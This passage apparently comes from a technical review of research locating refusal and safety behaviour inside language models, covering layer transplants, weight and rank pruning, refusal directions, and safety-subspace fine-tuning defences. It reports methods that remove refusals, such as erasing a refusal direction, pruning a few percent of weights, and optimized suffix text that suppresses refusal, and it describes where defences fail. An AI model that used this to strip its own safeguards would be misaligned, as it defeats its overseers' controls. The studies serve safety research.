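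Given this, a fall from 64 to 61 refusals is weak evidence that the last block did harm. The greedy method also favours a peak before the end. At each step it keeps the highest of several noisy counts, which tends to inflate the result, but at the last step only one block remains. Low counts are also uncertain, because a parent that answered a request once might refuse it the next time, and Zong and colleagues do not report a second run of the unmodified parent. Some of the 8 refusals after copying attention, or after copying five layers, could have occurred without any transplant.

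Any comparison between MLP and attention has to account for their different sizes. In a Qwen model of this design, each layer has about 204 million MLP weights and 29 million attention weights, so the attention matrices of all 28 layers hold about as many weights as the MLP matrices of one four-layer block, roughly 0.8 billion. Copying all the attention matrices produced 8 refusals, and copying single MLP blocks produced between 4 and 13. Attention therefore produced about as many refusals per weight as a typical MLP block. Although the MLP matrices together account for most of the refusal that transfers in this pair, they also contain most of the model's weights.

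The choice of parent models also limits the result. RealSafe's parent was already a fine-tuned reasoning model, so the RealSafe transplants locate an extra round of safety training, not the training that first turns a base model into an assistant. The Llama pair is harder to interpret because the paper describes saferlhf_ultra_sft as a fine-tuned version of the instruct variant of Llama-3.1-8B but names Llama-3.1-8B as its parent. If the recipient was the pretrained model, each transplant also carried part of Meta's instruction training.

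### Blocks that work only together

The interactions between blocks are better supported than the depth claim, because some of them are much larger than the noise. In the Llama pair, copying the eight blocks one at a time produced a total of 3 refusals on TwinPrompt and 1 on AdvBench, while copying all eight together produced 21 and 17. Testing only single blocks would have suggested that the MLP matrices hardly matter.

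The same effect is weaker in the RealSafe pair. Layers 16 to 19 gave at most 7 refusals on their own, but adding them to layers 8 to 11 raised the count by 16.

The same block of layers can increase refusals on one benchmark and reduce them on another. In the Llama pair, layers 20 to 23 alone produced no refusals on any benchmark. Adding them last raised the count from 12 to 21 on TwinPrompt, but adding them seventh, with one other block still missing, lowered it from 8 to 4 on SGXSTest. Zong and colleagues found similar irregularities within layers 8 to 11 of RealSafe, where copying the MLP matrices of layers 8 and 10 together gave 7 refusals on TwinPrompt and none on SGXSTest. With 30 prompts, some of these differences are probably due to chance, but the jump from 12 to 21 is hard to attribute to chance.

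One plausible reason for such interactions is that refusing takes several steps. A model has to detect that a request is harmful, carry that information forward and turn it into the opening words of a refusal. If training changed all these steps, a block that improves one of them has little visible effect until the blocks that improve the others are transplanted too. The transplant results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, because they show only whether the final answer was a refusal.

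Zong and colleagues also transplanted weights only from the aligned model into its parent. They did not test the reverse, so their results do not show which blocks the aligned model's refusals depend on.

### Judgments about a text

Laubrock did swap layers in both directions, testing the two judgments mentioned earlier: whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and whether a negated statement is true. The method, called stitching, combines the lower layers of one checkpoint with the remaining layers of another. The models were the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, which each have 32 layers. The texts were German textbook summaries, and the statements were sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". SFT had made the models worse at judging who wrote a text and much better at judging negated statements.

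The score is $d'$, which measures how well the answers separate the two classes. It is 0 at chance and negative when the model tends to order the items backwards. In Apertus, the same swap affects the two judgments differently.

| Apertus model | Authorship ($d'$) | Negated statements ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | −0.87 |
| SFT | −0.04 | 4.15 |
| First 8 layers from base, the rest from SFT | 0.59 | 4.15 |
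| First 8 layers from SFT, the rest from base | −0.50 | 1.21 |

Giving the SFT model the base model's first eight layers undid the damage to authorship judgments and kept the improvement on negation. That improvement disappeared only when more of the lower layers came from the base model, with a score of 1.33 at 12 base layers and −0.94 at 16. OLMo 2 followed a similar pattern. Putting its first six SFT layers into the base model lowered the authorship score to the SFT level, while the SFT model's gain on negation remained with eight base layers and disappeared with 16.

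The authorship result is less secure than the one for negation. All the scores are close to chance, and on a different set of texts, short chat messages, it took the first 16 SFT layers, rather than the first eight, to reproduce the effect of SFT in each model.

Laubrock also exchanged the models' internal states at selected tokens (activation patching) to find where in the prompt the change acts. Swapping weights cannot show this, because a layer applies the same weights to every token. After layer 16, exchanging the states of the summary's tokens had almost no effect on the authorship judgment, but exchanging those of the tokens after it, which contain the question and the cue for an answer, transferred the whole difference between the models. With the base model's states at these later tokens, the Apertus SFT model's score rose from −0.04 to 0.41.

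In the lower layers, the model's states for the statement itself sometimes carried the improvement. In OLMo 2, replacing only the base model's layer-12 states for a negated statement with the SFT model's transferred 82% of the improvement. From about the middle of the network onwards, the states for the tokens after the statement carried the improvement in all four models in which Laubrock traced it.

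The finding may extend to refusal. Laubrock cites Leong and colleagues (2025), who report that safety mechanisms tend to depend on the chat template, the fixed tokens that separate a user's message from the model's reply. If so, the layers that carry refusal could have much of their effect at a few tokens after the request, which a map of layers alone would not show.

### Reasoning and medical knowledge

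Lee and colleagues transplanted reasoning layers in six models, using displacement to choose the block of layers for each model. These transplants raised average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on a set of 87 mathematics problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition. Transplanting blocks of the same width that did not overlap the chosen one lowered average accuracy.

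These gains are modest, and the same 87 problems were used to choose the blocks. On 413 other problems from the same collection, accuracy rose in five of the six models, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and fell by 1 point in the sixth. After transplants of the chosen blocks, the models still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% after transplants that did not overlap the chosen block.

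The direction of a swap matters, as tests on a medical model show. UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with extra medical training, scored 73.0% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 63.2% for its parent. When Lee and colleagues copied layers 13 to 18 from UltraMedical into the parent, the parent's score rose by 6.4 points, about two-thirds of the gap. When they copied the parent's layers 13 to 18 into UltraMedical, its score barely changed, rising by 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

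Those six layers are therefore enough to transfer much of the skill, but the medical model works without them. The same may be true of refusal, but Lee and colleagues measured only mathematics, medicine, factual recall and text prediction.

For reasoning, the type of matrix may matter as well as the depth. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) compared, merged, froze and destroyed individual types of matrices. The results suggest that attention's output matrix, which writes the result of attention into the residual stream, is critical for reasoning, while the other matrices seem mainly to support fluent conversation. Size cannot explain this result, because the output matrix is much smaller than any of the MLP matrices. The result contrasts with Zong and colleagues' finding that the MLP matrices carried a large share of refusals. By its own account, however, the 2025 paper covers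 few model families, and some of its evidence is qualitative.

### Do different behaviours sit at different depths?

The swaps point to a range of depths. In the table, 0% is the input end of the network and 100% the output end.

| Behaviour | Model | Layers that carried the difference | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | RealSafe (Qwen 7B) | Best MLP block at 29–43%, but more in the second half overall | Zong and colleagues |
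| Refusal | saferlhf_ultra_sft (Llama 8B) | Mostly 0–50% | Zong and colleagues |
| Authorship judgments | Apertus 8B | 0–25% | Laubrock |
| Negated statements | Apertus 8B, OLMo 2 7B | Mainly 25–50% | Laubrock |
| Mathematical reasoning | Llama 8B | 47–72% | Lee and colleagues |
| Mathematical reasoning | OLMo 3 7B | 25–47% | Lee and colleagues |
| Medical questions | UltraMedical (Llama 8B) | 41–59% | Lee and colleagues |

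The depth for one behaviour varies between models about as much as it varies between behaviours, so the column does not show a separate location for each behaviour. The mathematics block in OLMo 3 occupies nearly the same depths as the negation repair in Apertus and OLMo 2, and hardly overlaps with the mathematics block in Llama. The studies also selected their layers in different ways, so their ranges don't measure the same thing.

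Only Laubrock compared two behaviours in the same models with the same method, and the depths differed. This is reasonable evidence that post-training can change different judgments at different depths. No comparable experiment covers refusal and a useful skill together, and anyone trying to protect one while retraining the other would need that result first. The hybrids also don't support a general rule that behaviour changes most in the last layers, where SFT tends to change the weights most.

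### Parts that never trained together

In a hybrid model, the upper layers receive input from lower layers they were never trained with. A weak result can therefore mean either that the transplanted layers contain little of the behaviour or that they depend on other layers that were not transplanted.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separates these possibilities by running all four combinations of early and late layers from a base model and its post-trained descendant. Both models continue the same prompt until they first disagree about the next token. Zhou then measures the margin $Y$, which is the score for the descendant's preferred token minus the score for the base model's. (These raw scores, called logits, are what a model converts into probabilities.) With $U$ for the early layers, $L$ for the late layers, and $B$ and $D$ for base and descendant, the effect of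 inserting the descendant's late layers is

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B)$$

when the early layers come from the base model, and

$$\Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)$$

when they come from the descendant. If the late layers worked independently, the two numbers would be equal.

In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion weights, the instruction-tuned model's late layers (roughly the last 40% of the network) raised the margin by 2.44 when they followed their own early layers, but by only 0.76 when they followed the base model's. They made the instruction-tuned model's token the top choice in 51% of cases with their own early layers and in 22% with the base model's. Copying only the late layers into the base models would therefore have shown less than a third of their normal effect on the margin.

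Some skills transfer much better. The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, raised the margin on mathematics prompts by 3.43 with the base model's early layers and by 3.28 with OpenMath2's own. The late layers of Tülu 3, which descends from the same base model, depended more on their own early layers after each stage of post-training. On a broader set of prompts, the gap between $\Delta_D$ and $\Delta_B$ was 0.46 after SFT, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 after RLVR. Comparing how well two behaviours survive a swap can therefore show how much their late layers depend on matching early layers, which is a separate question from where the behaviours sit.

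Zhou's test covers only a single token at the point of disagreement, not complete answers. Its average for instruction-tuned models mixes conversation and formatting prompts with a smaller number of safety prompts, with no separate figure for refusal.

A mismatch between parts can also create behaviour that neither parent model has. In Laubrock's authorship test, replacing only the first layer of the Apertus base model with the SFT version raised the score to 0.73, above both the base model's 0.43 and the SFT model's −0.04. Six of 18 Apertus hybrids and four of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside their parents' range. This happened in only one of 28 hybrids on a control task that SFT had hardly changed, so swapping parts does not disturb every judgment. But the models were close to chance on authorship and well above it on the control task, so a small disturbance can more easily reorder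 the authorship answers.

A hybrid's refusal behaviour therefore need not be inherited. A transplant could disrupt how the receiving model processes requests, making it refuse more often or refuse the wrong ones, without transferring a safety mechanism. Zong and colleagues did not test whether their hybrids kept their general abilities.

Two models that give identical answers can divide the work between layers differently. Zhou trained LoRA adapters on two base models to produce the same answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One version of the training requested each format in plain English and the other with a meaningless code. Everything else stayed the same, and nearly every response followed the requested format. In all six pairs of training runs, the late layers depended more on their own early layers when the model had learned the codes. Similarly, two developers could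 train their models to refuse the same requests in the same words, but transplanting layers could affect those refusals differently.

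## Disabling neurons, ranks and directions

Researchers disable part of an aligned model and check whether it still refuses, to find out what its refusals depend on. Transplanting parts of the model into its parent cannot show this. They have tried disabling single weights, ranks of weight matrices and directions in the residual stream. Disabling a small part often removes most refusals, but the changes post-training made to teach the model to refuse may be in a different part.

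### Single weights and ranks

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat contributes to refusals of harmful requests and, separately, to ordinary helpful answers. They picked out the weights that mattered only for refusals. They call these neurons, but each one is a single entry in a weight matrix. Disabling fewer than 3% of the 7B model's weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model.

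They also disabled ranks, which are routes through a matrix like those in the SVD example, but chosen for their effect on the model's responses. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, severely weakened safety. In one case, attack success on plainly worded requests rose to 71% while accuracy stayed at 58%.

The rank result is better evidence that refusal is separable. Random guessing would score about 38% on these six benchmarks, so a model that falls from 58% to just above 50% has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so gibberish would count as one.

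Some of their other edits did break the model. When they removed the weights most important for refusals, without sparing those needed for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing only the most important rank lowered it to 38%. Many of the weights most important for refusals are therefore also needed for any sensible answer. This overlap was smaller in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices.

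Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. In more than half of the 7B model's 1,024 heads, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But disabling the heads with the best scores weakened safety less than disabling the selected weights did, for the same loss of model accuracy. A part of the model can hold information about harm even if refusals do not depend on that part.

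### Safety layers

Another study from the same year looked at whole layers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, identified a short run of middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. A slide summary of the paper by Gahyun Baek sets out the evidence. The researchers compared a model's internal states for pairs of requests. In the early layers, a harmful and a harmless request looked about as similar as two harmless ones, and a gap between the two kinds of pair opened in the middle layers. The pretrained versions of the models had no such gap. (Phi-3 was left out of this comparison because Microsoft never released its base model.)

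To find where the block begins and ends, the researchers slightly rescaled the weights in candidate layers and watched how over-refusal changed, since they reasoned that over-refusal is a side effect of safety training. They settled on layers 6 to 12 in Llama 3 8B Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama 2 7B Chat, 6 to 11 in Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3 mini. Both Llama models have 32 layers, so their blocks lie in the first half of the network. Most of the refusals in Zong and colleagues' Llama transplants also came from that half.

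The gap shows where harmful requests start to look different inside the model, which may be some way before refusal is determined. Baek also notes that the study covered few models, used a small private dataset of 721 items and did not test strong jailbreaks.

These accounts of where safety sits are hard to compare. Seven whole layers of a 32-layer model hold over a fifth of its layer weights, while Wei and colleagues' selection is under 3% and scattered. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) lists four definitions of a safety region from recent papers: single weights, rows or columns of a matrix, runs of layers, and parts of LoRA adapters. It finds no shared standard for what such a region should do. Several of these answers could be right at once, because if refusing takes a chain of steps, breaking any one stops it, and different searches can each find a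 necessary part.

Different languages may also share the same safety regions. Han Zhao (2025) reports in *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching* that Poppi and colleagues used this to explain why harmful fine-tuning in one language broke safety in others.

### Why a necessary weight may not have learned to refuse

Wei and colleagues calculated their scores from the aligned model alone, so the scores don't show which weights post-training changed. Disabling a weight means setting it to zero. If a weight was 0.500 after pretraining and 0.503 after post-training, disabling it removes both the 0.003 that post-training added and the 0.500 from pretraining. Post-training changes weights only slightly relative to their size, so nearly all of what disabling removes comes from pretraining.

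A weight that helps a model recognize text about poison may be necessary for refusing a question about poison, even if post-training never changed that weight. To test whether a weight holds something learned in post-training, researchers would have to return it to its value before post-training and leave the other weights unchanged.

Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless instructions can weaken its refusals, so in their last experiment Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety while they fine-tuned the 7B model. With nothing frozen, fine-tuning on 50 examples raised attack success to 91%. It was still 91% with 48% of the weights frozen, and 85% with 67% frozen. Freezing clearly helped only with 10 examples, where attack success fell from 53% with nothing frozen to 23% with the most weights frozen.

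So the model stopped refusing even though the weights its refusals had depended on were intact. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. Li and colleagues report that freezing the safety layers they identified preserved safety much better, so the result may depend on which weights are frozen and on the training data.

### From a direction to a change in weights

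Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at the model's activity instead of its weights. A direction in the residual stream is a fixed pattern of numbers that the stream can contain more or less of. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, they found a direction that is present in different amounts for harmful and harmless requests. Erasing it from the stream made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones.

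Arditi and colleagues also show that erasing a direction from the activity is equivalent to changing the weights, which follows from the algebra of any weight matrix. Let $r$ be a direction of length 1, and let $y = Wx$ be what a matrix writes for the input $x$. The amount of $r$ in the output is $r^{\top}y$, and subtracting that much of $r$ gives

$$y - r\,(r^{\top}y) = (W - r\,r^{\top}W)\,x$$

The left side edits the output, and the right side edits the matrix. Take the two-by-two matrix from the SVD example, this time as an ordinary weight matrix, and the direction $(1, 1)$ scaled to length 1. The input $(1, 0)$ gives $(5, 3)$, which is $(4, 4)$ along the direction plus $(1, -1)$ across it. Erasing the direction leaves $(1, -1)$. The edited matrix gives the same result without any editing of the output:

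$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The change to the matrix has rank 1 (or 0, if the matrix wrote nothing along $r$). Since $W = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W$, the edit removes everything the matrix writes along $r$, including whatever the base model already wrote there, so it does not undo post-training.

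A single direction in the activity also doesn't imply a small or simple weight difference. Matrices in many layers can write to the same direction, and post-training could have adjusted all of them slightly, so finding the direction doesn't show which weights changed to produce it.

### How many directions control refusal

More than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization to search for other directions that control refusal and leave harmless answers almost unchanged. Erasing the standard direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 3.0 to 8.3 points in seven models. With the optimized directions, the loss was 1.8 to 4.4 points.

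In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of refusal directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ in which no amount is negative:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The $\lambda$s here are amounts of each direction and are unrelated to interpolation between models. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the directions inside had weak effects as dimensions were added. This increase was smaller in larger Qwen models, perhaps because their residual streams hold more numbers, 5,120 in the 14B model compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

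Perpendicular directions can still belong to the same mechanism. Erasing one in an early layer changes the input to later layers, which may reduce what they write along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this effect whichever of the two they erased. They therefore set a stricter test, which requires that erasing one direction leave the activity along the other unchanged in every layer. Several refusal directions passed, though each new one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together removed more refusals, and erasing four or more had a greater effect than erasing the standard direction. This is good evidence that the model has more than one mechanism for refusal.

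A search like this may also find directions that can block refusals but play no part in normal ones. To check, the researchers optimized text that would suppress one of the independent directions when added to the end of harmful requests. The text suppressed the direction, and the model complied 36% of the time. Prompts can therefore affect that direction, although ordinary requests may not.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reconciles the two results. It defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably both cause and suppress a behaviour. Safety refusals need only one dimension, though several different directions work about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions were not enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for eleven categories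 of refusal, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that refusal in reasoning models also depends on the chain of thought the model has written, which partly resists changes to the model's activity.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

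Models also decline questions they cannot answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested whether these refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set about finding someone's phone number, for example, might name a fictional person in one prompt and a real private individual in another. Each of these two prompts has a similarly worded control that the model should answer. They studied Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, both as released and after extra training in the two kinds of refusal.

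For each kind, they calculated the average difference in activity between refused prompts and their controls. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, far above what unrelated directions would give. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the common direction halfway between them, but this follows arithmetically from the cosine similarities, so it isn't separate evidence.

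A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, about as accurate as on safety refusals. But a classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. A simpler explanation could also be that many of the unanswerable prompts mention things that don't exist, so a classifier trained on them may learn to spot invented names, which would be little help on prompts about real things.

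The two kinds of refusal differed markedly only in the last layers. There, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" over words such as "sure", while the difference between the two directions separated words about the law and privacy from words about what information is available. Son and colleagues describe the model as first committing to a refusal and then specifying the grounds. Adding the directions to the models' activity made Llama refuse many more of the control prompts and Gemma only slightly more.

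If the two kinds of refusal share a direction, erasing it to disable safety could also make a model less willing to admit ignorance. The lower TruthfulQA scores are consistent with this, but Son and colleagues did not test it by erasing the shared direction.

### Does the base model already have a refusal direction?

Du and colleagues estimated refusal directions separately in base and aligned models, then applied the base model's direction to the aligned one. They counted how many answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests began with a stock refusal phrase. The table gives the refusal rates after erasing the direction for harmful requests and adding it for harmless ones.

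| Aligned model | Harmful, unmodified | Own direction erased | Base direction erased | Harmless, unmodified | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 85% |

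Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that base directions have limited effect on aligned models. The results for Gemma and Llama Instruct fit this conclusion well. In Gemma, erasing the aligned model's own direction removed every refusal, while erasing the base direction left 87%. Truthfulness directions, by contrast, transferred successfully in Llama Instruct. The base model's direction scored within 0.04 of the aligned model's own on all six datasets, on a scale where 1 means completely reversing the answers.

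However, their conclusion is too strong for Qwen. Removing the aligned model's own direction reduced refusal by 81 points, and removing the base model's direction reduced it by 72. Adding the base direction raised refusal by 24 points, compared with 65 for the aligned direction. At least in this small model, much of what refusal depends on after post-training was already there before it.

A failed transfer may mean that post-training gave refusal a new direction, or that the researchers had a poor estimate of the base model's direction. The second is a real possibility for Llama. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and erasing its own direction only lowered that to 17%. If a direction hardly affects refusals in the model it came from, its failure in another model is weak evidence of what post-training changed. The Llama directions also came from different token positions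 in each model's prompt, which could partly explain their low cosine similarity. In Gemma and Qwen, the layers and positions matched.

Different developers trained Tülu 3 SFT and Llama Instruct separately from the same base model. Erasing the Tülu direction from Llama Instruct cut its refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests, so the two rounds of post-training had produced overlapping directions. Both may have used something in the base model that the base estimate missed, or their training data may have contained similar refusals.

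Transfer from aligned models to base models works better. Du and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a direction from an aligned model controlled refusal in its base model, so the base model's later layers must already be able to turn that signal into a refusal. The base model lacks a reliable way to produce the signal when a request is harmful.

Base models also refuse some harmful requests without any such help. Recent ones may have picked this up from assistant transcripts or instruction data in their pretraining text, but older models do it too. In the discussion of the post *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), a co-author reports that Pythia 12B, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests, and all of them when the prompt described a helpful assistant. Many of these refusals were claims of incompetence, though, and a weak model might produce those for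 any request.

Post-training therefore probably builds refusal from abilities the model already has. Pretraining supplies an ability to recognize harmful topics and some ability to produce refusals, and post-training connects them dependably. In Qwen it seems to have strengthened an existing link, while in Gemma and Llama it may have built a new one. In either case, much of what refusal needs is in $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and does not appear in the weight difference $\Delta$. The part of $\Delta$ specific to refusal could be quite small, even if disabling any of a large number of pretrained weights would stop the model from refusing.

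## Testing whether safety has its own subspace in the weights

If the part of $\Delta$ that produces refusal is small, a developer might be able to find it and keep later training away from it. Many defences against harmful fine-tuning depend on this. They compute the alignment update, which is the weight difference between an aligned model and its base, and treat its strongest directions as a subspace that encodes safety. They then filter later updates against that subspace, but differ in which part they keep. SafeLoRA projects suspicious updates onto the alignment update, on the assumption that movement along it is safe. SaLoRA instead assumes that movement along the model's safety features overwrites safety, so it keeps updates perpendicular to them. SafeMERGE similarly compares updates with the safety subspace to decide which layers to merge with the aligned model's.

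In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the idea behind these defences on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. A filter can work as intended only if harmful and useful changes lie in different directions, so the researchers looked for directions that would separate the two.

### Splitting an update in two

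The SVD of the alignment update lists its routes from strongest to weakest. Let $U_k$ hold the output patterns of the $k$ strongest routes. The projection onto the alignment subspace is

$$P = U_k U_k^{\top}$$

For a later update $\Delta$, the matrix $P\Delta$ is the part of the update that acts along those output patterns, and $(I - P)\Delta$ is the rest, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose the weight difference from the SVD example is an alignment update. Its strongest output pattern is $(1, 1)$, which gives a projection matrix with 0.5 in every position. If later fine-tuning produces the update on the left below, the projection splits it like this:

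$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The energy-kept ratio is the share of the squared norm that survives the projection:

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\lVert P\Delta \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_F^2}$$

Here the fraction is 16/20, or 80%. A random direction in two dimensions would keep 50% on average, so this update is closer to the alignment direction than a random one would be on average.

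Ponkshe and colleagues varied $k$ from 1% to 99% of the possible directions. They also ran two controls, one with directions picked at random from the alignment update's list and one with directions from a random matrix.

### Useful and harmful updates

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each aligned model once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They projected each update onto the alignment subspace and added only the projected part to the aligned model. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini rate answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

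Neither update was concentrated in the alignment subspace. The amount of energy kept grew in proportion to the number of directions, and alignment directions kept about as much as random ones. But the effects on behaviour differed even when the energy was equal. The table shows the results with half the directions kept, using the random-matrix control.

| Model | Mathematics: aligned | Alignment half added | Random half added | Whole update added | Harmfulness: aligned | Alignment half added | Random half added | Whole update added |
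|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 25% | 22% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.51 | 3.34 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 26% | 25% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.15 | 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 55% | 53% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% | 65% | 64% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 76% | 75% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.48 | 2.12 |

In every model, the alignment half of an update had a larger effect than the random half, whether the update taught mathematics or harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update has a strong effect in the alignment directions, and that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally.

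The scores don't fully support the word "equally". Averaged over the five models, the alignment half accounted for 54% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 30% for the random half. For the gain in mathematics, the figures are 47% and 35%. The gaps in mathematics are only one to three points per model, which is close to the sampling error of GSM8K's 1,319 questions. The alignment directions may therefore hold somewhat more of the harmful change than of the mathematical skill. But a filter that blocked them would let through nearly half of the rise in harmfulness and remove nearly half of the gain in mathematics.

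An alignment update teaches a model much besides safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the test with base models they had trained only on safe answers. This training worked poorly in Llama 2 7B, lowering harmfulness from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scores 1.74. Harmful fine-tuning then raised the score only to 3.84, which left little added harm for any projection to separate. They found the same overall pattern in a version of Llama 3.2 1B they had trained for safety with DPO.

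### Filtering a contaminated update

A company that fine-tunes a model on customer data may have a few harmful examples among useful ones. To imitate this, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then used $I - P$ to remove the part of the update in the alignment subspace. As they removed more directions, mathematical performance and harmfulness fell together. Removing alignment directions reduced mathematical performance more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate either way.

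The published scores for this experiment are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the stated fraction of directions was removed or kept. The scores rise with the fraction, from near the aligned model's to near the fine-tuned model's, as they would if the fraction were kept. The caption also describes a projection that keeps it. At the midpoint, half the directions remain on either reading. Llama 2 7B scored 25% in mathematics and 2.15 for harmfulness at that point, both with alignment directions and with random ones. (The aligned model scored 20% and 1.74, and the contaminated model 30% and 3.08.) Qwen2.5 3B scored 65% and 1.69 with alignment directions, and 64% and 1.57 with random ones.

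The random controls matter because removing half of any update weakens it. A defence that does no better than a random projection may only be undoing some of the fine-tuning.

The lower harmfulness did not come from a loss of general ability or from indiscriminate refusal. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point at every setting, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at 3% to 6%. Ponkshe and colleagues also tried projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model, but this did not separate safety from mathematics in any of the ten layers they tested.

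### Comparing the main directions of different updates

The alignment update might be the wrong place to look for a safety subspace. In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates directly. For each update, they took the fewest output patterns that together hold a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the patterns for two updates, $k_1$ and $k_2$ in number, the mode subspace overlap is

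$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top} Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of patterns are perpendicular and 1 if the larger set can reproduce every pattern in the smaller. Large sets overlap by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, random sets of 1,000 and 500 patterns have an expected overlap of 1,000/4,096, or about 0.24.

All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should overlap most, since both change refusal, though in opposite directions. That pair did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any model. The harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update.

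The training set-up could explain part of this. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from a different developer's much longer training. That explanation does not fit the models trained only on safe answers, where the mathematics update overlapped with the safety update more than the harmful update did, but those models had learned little safety.

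The measure also covers only the patterns that hold most of an update's energy, so it could miss a small component specific to refusal.

### Comparing activity on harmful and harmless prompts

The fourth experiment applied the same overlap measure to the models' internal activity. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model and recorded the state of the last generated token at every layer. The states from the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts. Replacing the mathematics prompts with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal gave similar results.

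This is the weakest of the four tests, because two groups of points can fill the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one cloud of points is on the left of a sheet of paper and another is on the right. Each cloud varies in both dimensions, so their subspaces have an overlap of 1, but a line can still separate them. Classifiers did separate harmful from harmless requests in the attention-head experiments.

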